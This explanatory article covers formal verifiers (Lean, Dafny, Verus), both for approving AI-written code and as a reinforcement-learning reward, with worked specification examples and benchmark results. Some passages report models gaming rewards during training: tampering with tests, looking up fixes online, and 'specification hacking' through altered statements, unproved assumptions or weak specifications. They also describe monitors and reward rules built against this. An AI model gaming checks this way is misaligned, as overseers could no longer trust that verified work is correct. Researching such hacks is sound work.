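# Formal verifiers for code and proofs as safety assurance and as training reward

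## What a formal verifier is and the two jobs it is given

A formal verifier is a computer program that applies rules of logic to accept or reject a proof, or a program together with a statement of what that program must do. Its verdict on a program covers every possible input, whereas ordinary testing runs the software on some inputs and checks the output. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) traces the underlying methods to the 1960s and to computer scientists such as Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra. Well-known verifiers include Lean, which checks mathematical proofs, and Dafny and Verus, which check annotated programs. Engineers have used such tools on an operating system kernel, a C compiler and Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules.

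Advances in AI have given these tools two new jobs. People can use a verifier to approve software that an AI system wrote, without reading the code. AI developers can also use the verifier's verdict as a reward, the score that guides a model's training. Both jobs depend on what it means for a verifier to accept a program, which a short example can show.

### A program and its proof

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, use a Dafny program called Find as their example. It searches an array `a` of whole numbers, from the left, for the number `x`. It returns the first position that holds `x`, or the length of the array if `x` is absent. (Positions count from 0.)

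```
method Find(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (i: int)
  // SPECIFICATION
  ensures 0 <= i <= a.Length                         // postcondition 1
  ensures i < a.Length ==> a[i] == x                 // postcondition 2
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] != x       // postcondition 3
{
  // IMPLEMENTATION, with two proof annotations inside
  i := 0;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length                     // annotation 1
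    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] != x   // annotation 2
  {
    if a[i] == x { return; }                         // found: stop here
    i := i + 1;                                      // otherwise move on
  }
}
```

The specification is the formal statement of what the program must guarantee. Here it consists of three postconditions, the lines that begin with `ensures`. They require that the result be between 0 and the array's length, that `x` be at the result's position if the result is less than the length, and that `x` not appear at any earlier position. A specification may also contain preconditions, which limit the inputs the program must handle. Find has none, so it must work for every array, including an empty one.

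Dafny imposes two more requirements by default. First, the loop must end. Dafny usually guesses the quantity that shrinks on each pass, as Instituto Superior Técnico's *Software Specification* course notes explain, and in `Find` that quantity is the number of positions still to examine. Second, a method can't modify anything if it doesn't list what it may modify, according to Microsoft Research's *Dafny Quick Reference*. Without this second rule, a program could write `x` into position 0 of any non-empty array, return 0, and meet all three postconditions.

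The implementation is the code that runs, while the proof annotations are used only for verification. They are needed because a verifier cannot try the loop on every array. It instead analyzes one arbitrary pass through the loop, using only the invariants as information about earlier passes. Dafny turns the whole text into proof obligations, which are separate logical statements that each need a proof, and sends them to an SMT solver, an automatic logic solver.

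The reasoning for `Find` is short enough to follow by hand. Before the loop starts, `i` is 0, so there are no earlier positions and both invariants hold. During a pass, `i` is at least 0 and below the length, so reading `a[i]` is safe. If `a[i]` equals `x`, the method returns and every postcondition holds. Otherwise, position `i` is now also known not to hold `x`, so the invariants hold again for `i + 1`. If the loop finishes without returning, `i` equals the length, and the invariant then implies that `x` is not in the array.

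Without the two invariants, the program behaves the same way, but Dafny rejects it because it can no longer prove the claim about earlier positions. A rejection therefore means that the proof is missing or incomplete, and the code may still be correct.

### What acceptance adds to passing tests

A unit test runs a program on one chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Suppose someone wrote a version of Find that stopped after a thousand positions and reported that `x` was absent. It would pass every test that used shorter arrays, but Dafny would reject it because the specification covers arrays of any length.

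More tests reduce the chance of missing a bug, but slowly. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues calculate that if a bug affects a share ε of inputs, the program passes *k* random tests with probability (1 − ε)^*k*. A thousand random tests therefore miss a bug on one input in 10,000 about 90% of the time. Good testers choose inputs deliberately, and a test aimed at a known kind of bug is much more likely to catch it, but the tester still has to think of the bug. Amrollahi and colleagues give the example of the binary search in Java's standard library, where nobody noticed for nearly a decade that a sum overflowed on very large arrays.

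The guarantee holds only relative to the specification. Without Find's last postcondition, the one about earlier positions, Dafny would accept a method whose whole body is `i := a.Length`. The proof would be valid, but the program would be useless because it would report "not found" every time. Tan separates the specification a program was given from the one its author intended, and a verifier checks the program only against the first. The difference between what a specification says and what people need from the software is called the specification gap, and proof cannot close it.

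### Why finding is harder than checking

A proof can take years to find, but checking it is mechanical. This is an example of what researchers call the generation-verification gap. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea to the difference between recall and recognition in human memory, and to the P versus NP question in computer science, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

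The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, gives a sense of the scale. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C code. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code, by the figures in Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*. Checking needs no insight and little time. Ma and colleagues give Dafny 30 seconds per attempt and count a timeout as a failure. (A Dafny check does include some automatic search by the solver; in Lean the finished proof contains every step.)

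Checking a solution is not always easier than producing one. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's models, argues that in everyday programming, coding agents now produce complex solutions easily and reliable checking has become the harder part. The team reasons that every check stands in for what a person wanted, and people rarely state that in full. A formal verifier makes it easy to compare a program with its specification, but checking that the specification matches what somebody intended remains as hard as the Qwen Team describes.

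Informal mathematics falls in between. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), language models reviewed their own solutions to difficult open-ended problems and judged steps correctly more often than they had written correct steps. Checking was easier than solving here too, but the verdicts were still a model's judgments, and some were wrong.

### Approving work without reading it

Kleppmann argues for the approval job. If an AI system delivers code along with a proof, nobody needs to trust the system or inspect its work, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the system has to try again. Programmers already seldom look at the machine code their compilers produce. For Find, a reviewer would read the three postconditions but not the loop.

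This saves more reading when the specification is short. Find's specification fits in three lines. In SWE-Proof, a benchmark built from real changes to Python projects, the median specification is 117 lines long, according to Ma and colleagues, and a reviewer would have to understand all of it. Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty moves to the specification but counts this as progress, because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand.

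### The verdict as a training reward

The same check takes little effort to run, so it can replace human judges in training. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover. AlphaProof trained on some 80 million machine-translated statements (Nature Asia, 2025), and no panel of mathematicians could grade that many attempts.

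The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. The model writes an answer to a task, and a reward function gives the answer a numerical score. An update to the model's weights then makes the choices in high-scoring answers more likely and those in low-scoring answers less likely. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the model learns to imitate a reference answer word by word, so even a valid proof counts as an error where it departs from the reference. When the score comes from a fixed, automatic check, such as a test suite, a comparison with a known answer or a formal verifier, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

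A raw score is not quite enough, because the update needs to know whether an answer did better or worse than expected. Older methods train a second model to predict the score. That is difficult when the only score arrives at the end of a long proof. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind the training runs of both Tan and Ma and colleagues, compares attempts with one another instead. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt *i* receives an advantage:

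*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 for an accepted program and 0 for anything else, and one attempt in a group of eight succeeds. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38, so the update strongly increases the probability of the accepted program.

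If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator so that the formula does not divide by zero. The verifier has checked all eight attempts, but the model has learned nothing about the task. This is the normal outcome on hard tasks. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, a group of eight contains no success with probability 0.99⁸, or about 92%.

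*What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses that a group of eight successes also teaches nothing, because all eight get the same score. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general formula: for a success rate *p* and a group of size *G*, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is 1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*. For groups of eight, the formula gives the following values.

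| Success rate per attempt | Groups with both successes and failures |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

Larger groups are the obvious remedy, but they take much more compute. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) shows that the group has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the success rate. An even chance of seeing at least one success takes 69 attempts at a success rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%.

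He et al. trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems with all-or-nothing rewards and found that 28–45% of training batches gave no signal. Those problems were of middling difficulty and had answers that a program could compare. The signal can be much scarcer for verified code. In *ANCORA*, Yang (2026) began with a small model that produced valid Verus output about 0.4% of the time. At that rate, about 97% of groups of eight outputs contain only failures and give no signal. Reinforcement learning from that starting point failed, so Yang first had to fine-tune the model on its own accepted outputs, which raised the rate to 26.6%.

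Some models start from a higher base. The largest model that Ma and colleagues trained could already write acceptable code and proofs for 66.1% of held-out tasks in DafnyBench, a collection of mostly small Dafny programs. The same model started at 3.1% on SWE-Proof when the task was to restore missing proof annotations. Whether an all-or-nothing reward is too sparse to learn from therefore depends on the model and the tasks.

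### Other rewards, and two claims about this one

Most training for code uses unit tests as the reward. Tests are easy to run in bulk, but a model can pass them with a wrong program or by cheating. In the Qwen Team's experiments, agents looked up the original fix online or tampered with the tests. The share of the team's benchmark tasks "solved" by a hack fell from 28.57% to 0.56% after the team added a filter for poor tasks and a monitor for such behavior.

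A learned reward model is a second AI model that predicts how good people would find an answer. It can judge things no test covers, such as whether an explanation is clear. But its predictions are approximate, and a model that trains against it for long enough tends to find answers that score well without being good. A formal verifier doesn't rely on such predictions, or on a sample of inputs as tests do. Someone has to supply a specification, though, and any gap between it and what people want carries over into the reward.

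Enthusiasts make two stronger claims for verifier reward. Ma and colleagues make a version of both, describing verifiers as a dense and unusually trustworthy source of reward.

A dense reward distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The arithmetic above shows that a bare verdict cannot do this, so the claim that verifiers provide dense reward has to rest on the other information they return. Dafny reports which proof obligations failed, and Ma and colleagues give partial credit for those that passed. Yang advises against partial credit because it repeatedly made the final model worse in exploratory Verus runs. The two may not conflict, since Yang rewarded surface features such as the presence of required clauses, which are weaker evidence of progress than discharged obligations. Yang's runs were also not a controlled comparison.

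The other claim is that nobody can game the reward. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives the strongest version, that a proof checker "cannot be flattered". This is nearly true when the statement is fixed and the verifier has no errors, because persuasive writing cannot make an invalid proof pass. But a model in training may be able to change the statement or insert an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. It can also do neither and satisfy a specification that is too weak, as the one-line Find does by always reporting "not found". Tan, who describes verifiers as an ideal reward signal for correctness, observed models doing this in Dafny and called it specification hacking.

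## How to choose between Lean, Dafny and Verus

Dafny and Verus leave most of the proof to an SMT solver. Lean requires a complete proof, which a small program called the kernel checks step by step. Writing a proof therefore takes less work in Dafny or Verus, but relying on it requires more trust in the tool. Language models now do much of the work of writing proofs, so the extra work Lean requires is less of a disadvantage than it used to be.

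### How Dafny and Verus use a solver

Dafny works backwards from what must be true at the end. If the invariant must hold after `i := i + 1`, then the invariant with `i + 1` in place of `i` must hold before it. Dijkstra called this condition the weakest precondition, because it is the least demanding one that guarantees the desired result. *The Making of Lean* (de Moura, 2025) describes a generator that applies this kind of reasoning to the annotated program and sends the results to Z3, the SMT solver behind both Dafny and Verus.

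For `Find`, let `n` be the length of the array, and let Post(i) stand for the three postconditions when the method returns `i`. The method then produces six proof obligations, which researchers also call verification conditions:

```
Inv(i) means: 0 <= i <= n, and for all j, if 0 <= j < i then a[j] != x

entry          Inv(0)
safe read      Inv(i) and i < n                  implies  0 <= i < n
early return   Inv(i) and i < n and a[i] == x    implies  Post(i)
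preservation   Inv(i) and i < n and a[i] != x    implies  Inv(i+1)
exit           Inv(i) and i >= n                 implies  Post(i)
termination    Inv(i) and i < n and a[i] != x    implies  0 <= n-(i+1) < n-i
```

The first five restate the argument made by hand, which is an induction with entry as the base case and preservation as the inductive step. Ma and colleagues sort obligations into five kinds: postconditions, preconditions, safety, loop invariants and termination. `Find` produces every kind except preconditions, which have to be proved when a program calls another method.

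Z3 tests an obligation by looking for a counterexample. For preservation, it assumes that everything to the left of "implies" is true and that Inv(i+1) is false. Then some position `k`, no later than `i`, must hold `x`. This contradicts `a[i] != x` if `k` equals `i`, and the invariant if `k` is earlier. No counterexample exists, so the obligation holds for arrays of every length.

The phrase "for all j" is the hard part. Z3 reaches the contradiction only after it applies the invariant to `k`, and nothing in the formula singles out that choice. Real programs produce many such statements, and a solver that picks unhelpful values can reach its time limit without an answer.

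The obligations also explain why Dafny rejects `Find` without its second annotation. Without that annotation, Dafny could assume only that `i` equals `n` when proving the exit obligation. For a one-element array that holds `x`, with `i` equal to 1, this assumption is true but postcondition 3 is false. The real loop never reaches that state, because it returns at position 0, but the remaining invariant does not rule it out.

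### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof is an expression of that type, called a proof term. The kernel works out the type of the term and accepts the theorem if it matches the statement. Here is the main part of the preservation obligation as a Lean theorem, with the array simplified to a function from positions to numbers:

```
theorem preserved (a : Nat → Int) (x : Int) (i : Nat)
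    (inv  : ∀ j, j < i → a j ≠ x)       -- no earlier position holds x
    (here : a i ≠ x) :                  -- position i does not hold x
    ∀ j, j < i + 1 → a j ≠ x :=         -- so no position up to i holds x
  fun j h =>
    match Nat.lt_or_eq_of_le (Nat.le_of_lt_succ h) with
    | .inl earlier => inv j earlier     -- case j < i
    | .inr same    => same ▸ here       -- case j = i
```

The last four lines are the proof term. The hypothesis `inv` works like a function that takes a position `j` and a proof that `j < i`, and returns a proof that `a j ≠ x`. Z3 had to search for the value `k` at which to apply the invariant. The Lean proof records the corresponding choice as `inv j earlier`, so the kernel doesn't need to search.

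Few people write proof terms by hand. Most use tactics, which are commands that search for a term. The kernel rejects any bad term that a faulty tactic produces, so Lean can borrow methods from SMT solvers without trusting them. Slides from Lean (2026) present `grind`, a tactic that uses such methods and produces ordinary proof terms. In an algebra example from de Moura, `grind` takes milliseconds to produce a term with more than 20,000 parts.

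To verify a program in Lean, an engineer can write it as a Lean function and prove a theorem about it. Existing Rust code has to be translated into Lean first. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool called Aeneas to do this. The translated code represents every possible overflow or out-of-bounds access as an explicit failure, which the proof has to rule out. Lean also has tools that generate proof obligations much as Dafny does, but according to the Lean slides, this approach has not scaled in proof assistants so far.

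### Automation, speed and failures

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code it verifies | Dafny's own language | Rust | Lean's own language, or Rust translated into it |
| Usual integers | Unbounded | Fixed-width, as in Rust | Either |
| What finds the proof | Z3, guided by annotations | Z3, guided by annotations | A person, a model or a tactic |
| What the user has afterwards | A verdict | A verdict | A proof that others can check |

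According to Tan, more automation makes proofs faster to write but limits what they can express. That limit matters for software such as SampCert, an Amazon library that adds random noise to data to protect privacy. According to de Moura, its correctness proof depends on Fourier analysis, number theory and topology. Its developers could take these from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, which by 2025 had more than two million lines.

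Lean's speed depends on whether its libraries are already loaded. In Ganguly and colleagues' system, loading them takes tens of seconds, but checking a submission after that takes about 0.2 seconds. A solver's running time is harder to predict, because a small edit can change which values the solver tries, and a proof that used to work may time out. De Moura listed stability among the main problems of automated provers in *past, present and future* (2018), and it was still on the list in 2025. A finished Lean proof already contains its steps, so an edit elsewhere in the program can break it only by changing something the proof uses.

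When an obligation fails in Dafny or Verus, the error message gives its location, so a model has something specific to repair. A timeout is much less informative, because the obligation may be false or merely difficult. Lean shows the unproved goal. Ganguly and colleagues point out that this feedback is local, and a badly chosen lemma may cause trouble only many steps later. A Lean prover can also try to prove the opposite of the statement. If that works, the user knows the code or the specification is wrong and can stop looking for a proof.

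Models tend to make different kinds of errors in the three languages. In *AlgoVeri*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked Google's Gemini 3 Flash through 15 rounds of repair. In Dafny, the model fixed its syntax within a few rounds and then worked on the logic. In Verus, it kept making syntax and type errors to the end. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to Verus adding its own rules to Rust's, and to the scarcity of Verus code in training data. In Lean, the model often cited nonexistent lemmas or misapplied real ones.

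### How much software the user has to trust

The trusted base is all the software and assumptions that must be correct for a verifier's acceptance to be reliable. For Dafny and Verus, it includes Z3 and the program that generates the proof obligations. Zhao and colleagues describe Z3 as a massive system with a known history of bugs. For a theorem in Lean, the main component is the kernel. Kernels can have bugs too, but independent programs can check the same proof.

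In *Lean*, De Moura (2026) makes it a central argument for Lean that code and proofs share one language, so they need no translation layer between them, and that users can export proofs for others to check. A solver-based tool has more layers where an error could go unnoticed. De Moura helped create the solver Z3 and is now Lean's chief architect, so he knows both designs well and has a stake in Lean.

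The argument for Lean is strongest for programs written in Lean, but most software isn't. Amazon's proofs about Cedar concern a Lean model, which engineers test against the Rust code that customers run. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead translated Rust into Lean automatically. For 27 of 1,007 problems, they had to rewrite the code or part of the specification before it could be translated. One rewrite replaced a floating-point square root with an integer version. They also ran the Rust and Lean versions of 105 programs on 19,555 test cases and found no differences. These tests are good evidence that the translation is correct, but they don't prove it. Verus works directly on the Rust source, so its users don't need a second version of the program.

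Bad specifications are probably a bigger risk than solver bugs for most projects, and choosing a verifier with a smaller kernel doesn't prevent them. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) inspected a sample of programs that the verifiers had accepted. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original task.

### How well language models do in each

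"Vericoding" is Bursuc and colleagues' word for generating verified code from a formal specification. Their benchmark has 12,504 tasks: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They drew on older benchmarks, programming exercises and software documentation, and used language models to translate many tasks between the three languages. They then tested nine models on tasks that had passed quality checks. Each model had to write both the code and the proof. On most tasks it had five attempts, and it received the error messages after each failure.

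The benchmark's best-known results, 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean, count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. The best single model did considerably worse. The table also shows results from AlgoVeri, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues built to compare the three languages more fairly.

| Share of tasks solved | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding (2025), any of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
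| Vericoding (2025), best single model | 68% | 31% | 18% |
| AlgoVeri (2026), Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | 25% | 8% |
| AlgoVeri (2026), GPT-5.3 Codex | 43% | 12% | 12% |

Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus was harder than Dafny because it requires proofs about machine-level details such as overflow. They think Lean did worst because models had learned it mainly from mathematics. They also note that a person working in Lean constantly sees the state of the proof, while the models saw it only five times per task.

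Much of Lean's low score in 2025 came from how researchers ran the models. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, reran 423 of the Lean tasks. With the original procedure and reasoning mode off, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, hardly more than the 22.5% that GPT-5 had solved in 2025. When Yao turned reasoning on, added a search tool for Mathlib, and let the model keep working on its earlier attempts for up to 50 calls, it solved 95.0%.

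AlgoVeri removes another source of confusion by using specifications that experts wrote to have the same meaning in all three languages, for 77 textbook algorithms. Models still did best in Dafny, which suggests that its automation helped the models of early 2026. The order of Verus and Lean is less certain. The table counts only solutions that also passed a language model's check for cheating and for algorithms simpler than the task required. Without that check, GPT-5.3 Codex did better in Lean (23%) than in Verus (14%). Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that matching the specifications made some of them unnatural in Lean.

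By October 2026, the strongest systems were solving nearly every task in several older benchmarks. In Dafny, Ma and colleagues' largest model wrote acceptable code and proofs for 93.5% of held-out DafnyBench tasks after training. In Lean, Ganguly and colleagues gave Anthropic's Fable 5 EasyProver, a system that lets the model delegate parts of a proof to copies of itself. With EasyProver, Fable 5 settled all 77 AlgoVeri tasks it was given and 597 of 600 proof obligations in NTP4VC, a benchmark based on existing verification projects. Specialized provers had earlier solved at most 3% of the NTP4VC tasks.

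Serbanuta and colleagues, who work for a company that makes a Lean-based Rust verifier, made the closest recent comparison between Lean and Verus. They used VeriContest, a set of competitive programming problems in Rust that come with Verus specifications. The task was to prove existing code correct. In the benchmark's original tests, the best model, GPT-5.5, found a Verus proof on its first try for 13.95% of problems. Serbanuta and colleagues translated all 1,007 problems into 1,325 Lean theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved every one, at a median cost of $1.20.

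But the same model, Opus 5.5, also did well in Verus. On the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, it got only 18 right on the first attempt, but 49 when it could revise its answer up to ten times, at a median cost of $0.92. The low original score therefore seems to have come largely from using an older model and allowing a single try, and is weak evidence against Verus. However, the Verus proofs had been public for months, so Opus 5.5 may have seen some of them in training, while no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before.

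Strong systems still fail on many harder tasks. Ganguly and colleagues generated new statements about Rust programs translated into Lean, and EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 within 30 minutes each. The rate was 84.1% for statements about edge cases and 31.0% for explicit contracts. *Vero* (2026) tests models on whole software repositories in Lean, where they must write many connected pieces of code and prove them correct. The best system fully solved 27 of the 43 repositories. *Vero* found that models could handle the individual proofs but struggled to organize a large project.

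These results cannot be used to rank the three verifiers, partly because the tasks differ so much. For example, EasyProver was given fixed theorems about AlgoVeri programs, while Zhao and colleagues' models also had to write the algorithms. Researchers also count success differently, and some include cases where the system proves a task's statement false. On VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks, the company Harmonic proved 160 statements and proved or disproved 183, so its score is 85% or 97% depending on whether disproofs count.

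Faulty specifications distort the comparison further. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a Lean benchmark of 161 programming tasks, and found errors in 80 of its reference specifications. CLEVER's creators accepted all the findings. The Lean portion of the vericoding benchmark had included the same 161 tasks, and the nine models together solved only 8% of them. Sosso and colleagues' best AI agent wrote programs and proved them correct for 92.3% of the specifications they considered sound. Better models and tools account for some of that difference, and so do self-contradictory specifications, which a model cannot be expected to satisfy.

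### Which verifier suits which job

For mathematics, Lean is the clear choice of the three. Its Mathlib library supplies the definitions and earlier results that a new proof needs, and mathematicians can check a finished proof without trusting the system that found it.

For systems code in Rust, Verus is the natural starting point. It can verify the code engineers intend to ship, including low-level features that a translator into Lean may not support. For example, the pipeline that Ganguly and colleagues used excluded hash tables, closures and some uses of references. Microsoft and Amazon already use Verus. Translating into Lean makes more sense when the translator supports the code and someone outside the project needs to check the proof. Serbanuta and colleagues stress that a successful Verus verification cannot be rechecked outside Verus.

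For algorithmic code, Dafny usually requires the least effort. Its unbounded integers and automatic memory management let the author concentrate on the algorithm, which helps people and weaker models most. A team with access to a frontier model can reasonably choose Lean and keep a proof that others can check, for about a dollar on problems like those in VeriContest. Not all cheap models can do this. In a ten-theorem sample from VeriContest, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none, while Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at medium effort or above.

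For high-volume training, the best choice depends on what the model can already do. On AlgoVeri, the open model Qwen3-235B solved about 18% of tasks in Dafny and 4% in Lean per attempt, with 15 rounds of repair each. If all tasks were equally hard, a group of eight attempts would contain no success about 20% of the time in Dafny and 73% of the time in Lean, so Dafny would give such a model much more to learn from. Lean better suits training on mathematics and models strong enough to succeed in Lean regularly. It also checks proofs quickly when libraries are preloaded, which helps when a training run needs millions of checks.

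## How to write a specification and test that it says enough

A verifier can accept wrong code if the specification is weak, as it does with the version of `Find` that always reports "not found". A weak specification also affects other code, because Dafny and Verus check one method at a time. When one method calls another, the verifier uses the called method's specification and ignores its code. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that proofs about the caller can therefore use only what that specification guarantees, even if the code does more.

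### Soundness and completeness

A specification divides all pairs of input and output into those it allows and those it excludes. It allows input *x* with output *y* when

Pre(*x*) implies Post(*x*, *y*)

where Pre stands for all the preconditions together and Post for all the postconditions. If the input breaks a precondition, the implication is true whatever the output is, so the specification promises nothing about that input.

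A specification is sound if it allows all correct behavior, and complete if it excludes all wrong behavior. If R is the set of correct input-output pairs and S is the set of pairs the specification allows, soundness means R ⊆ S and completeness means S ⊆ R. An unsound specification causes the verifier to reject good programs, which people tend to notice. An incomplete one causes it to accept bad programs, and the verifier's output gives no sign of the error.

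Huang and colleagues define R as whatever an existing program does. Under that definition, a successful Dafny check proves that the specification is sound but not that it is complete. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) and *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) use "sound" and "complete" the other way round.

The extreme case of an incomplete specification is a vacuous one. The postcondition `ensures true` holds for every output, and the precondition `requires false` rules out every input, so neither gives a caller any useful information. A verifier can detect both by trying to prove that the precondition is always false or the postcondition always true. When Wang and colleagues ran this check on 7,081 model-written specifications that Verus had accepted, it flagged only 104. Specifications that are incomplete but not vacuous are much more common.

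### The Max example

Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Dafny method called Max. Its code scans an array of natural numbers and returns the largest, or −1 if the array is empty. It comes with this specification:

```
method Max(a: array<nat>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0                   // the array is not empty
  ensures forall k ::                     // m is at least every element
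    0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
```

The postcondition sounds like a definition of the maximum, but it is only half of one. For the array [2, 5, 3] it accepts 5, and it also accepts 6, 10 and every larger number. A program that returns the sum of the array satisfies it on every input, and the proof takes three invariants:

```
  m := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
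    invariant m >= 0
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> m >= a[k]
  {
    m := m + a[i];
    i := i + 1;
  }
```

Adding a natural number never makes `m` smaller, so `m` stays at least as large as every earlier element. The new `m` is also at least `a[i]`, because the old `m` was not negative. The proof is valid, and the program returns 10 for [2, 5, 3].

The missing clause is `ensures m in a[..]`, which requires the result to occur in the array.

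| Result for [2, 5, 3] | At least every element | Occurs in the array | Allowed by both clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Yes | No | No |
| 10 | Yes | No | No |

Only 5 satisfies both clauses. Every non-empty array has exactly one such answer. If two numbers satisfied both clauses, each would be an element of the array and at least as large as the other, so they would be equal.

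Huang and colleagues consider the precondition too strong because it excludes empty arrays, which the code handles. Their complete specification drops it and adds a clause that the result is −1 when the array is empty. This is an improvement if −1 is a deliberate signal, because callers then need that guarantee. If −1 is an accident of the code, it is better to keep the precondition so that callers don't rely on that result.

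The same clause is easy to leave out in practice. Wang and colleagues found that the official specification for a benchmark task called `min_array` did not require the minimum to occur in the array. According to a comment in the file, the clause was lost in a translation from Dafny. Five models had written 11 accepted specifications for this task, and all 11 included the clause. After Wang and colleagues added the clause to the official specification, Verus proved 10 of the 11 equivalent to it.

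It helps to look for the simplest program that satisfies a specification. Returning the sum, for example, satisfies the first version of Max. If that program is unacceptable, the specification is missing a clause. Authors often forget to say what must stay the same. In *VeriEquivBench*, Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025) found an expert-written specification that did not fix the length of an array. A specification that copies the algorithm can also copy its mistakes. Zeng and colleagues told the model that drafted their own specifications not to use recursive definitions, so that the specifications would describe the result and not the algorithm.

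### Testing with right and wrong answers

The simplest way to test a specification is to try it on examples. A known correct pair, such as input [2, 5, 3] with output 5, tests soundness. Both versions of Max's specification pass that test, so it takes a deliberately wrong output, such as 10, to show that the first version is incomplete.

Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark on this idea. It has 581 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces, and an AI agent must turn each English description into a precondition and a postcondition in Verus. Four kinds of tests then check the answer. The paper illustrates them with a search for the leftmost position of a number in a sorted array, where the right output is −1 if the number is absent:

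| Test | Example | Right verdict | A faulty specification that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid input | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | Allow | Requires every element to be larger than the one before |
| Invalid input | [3, 2, 3] | Exclude | Checks only the array's length |
| Correct output | −1 when searching the first array for 24 | Allow | Accepts only positions inside the array |
| Wrong output | Position 3 when searching the first array for 20 | Exclude | Accepts any position that holds 20 |

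Tests of a specification should include invalid inputs, to check that the precondition rejects them. If the precondition for binary search admits unsorted arrays, the program must handle those too, and a correct binary search would fail verification.

The wrong cases came mostly from Codeforces "hacks", inputs that competitors write to break one another's solutions. When a hack succeeds, the broken program's output is a realistic wrong answer. Verus specifications are logical statements that normally cannot run, so Agarwal and colleagues extended a Verus feature that compiles them into Rust. The average problem had 21 invalid inputs, 80 valid inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 wrong ones.

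Each agent had $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their answers did not compile. Newer models would probably score higher. GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6% if the tests had used only valid inputs and correct outputs, so about a quarter of the specifications that passed those tests still accepted an invalid input or a wrong output. The model could often solve a problem even when its specification was faulty. In a set of 187 such problems, it wrote a correct Python program for 153.

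Most software has no archive of hacks, so Huang and colleagues generate wrong answers from a working program. A language model proposes inputs, the program runs on them, and the model changes the outputs to wrong ones that a weak specification might accept. For the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], where Max returns 5, the wrong outputs were 14 (the sum), 100 and 3, and for an empty array the wrong output was 99. The original specification excludes only the 3, so it scores one out of four. Dropping the precondition and requiring the result to be an element of any non-empty array raises the score to three, and adding the clause about −1 raises it to four. The team produced 58,256 such tests for 5,002 Dafny programs for about $250.

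They then used the score as a training reward. The model received a program without its annotations and had to write the specification and the proof annotations. It earned 0.05 for output that contained Dafny code, 0.15 more if the code compiled, 0.30 more if it verified, and up to 0.50 for the share of wrong outputs its specification excluded. A vacuous specification earned nothing, because otherwise the model could learn to write one whenever a meaningful attempt might fail. The model also earned nothing if it changed the code or used `assume`, which tells Dafny to accept a claim without proof.

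Huang and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion parameters on 232 contest programs not used in this training. The training raised its verified rate on a single attempt from 5.4% to 10.4%, and the share of wrong outputs its specifications excluded from 18.2% to 24.3%. GPT-5.1, a much larger model, reached 11.1% and 19.6%. Huang and colleagues think the two measures improved together because a caller is easier to verify when the methods it calls have precise specifications. Both parts of the reward were necessary. When the reward for verification was removed for a smaller model, its specifications excluded more wrong outputs, but its verified rate fell below its level before the training.

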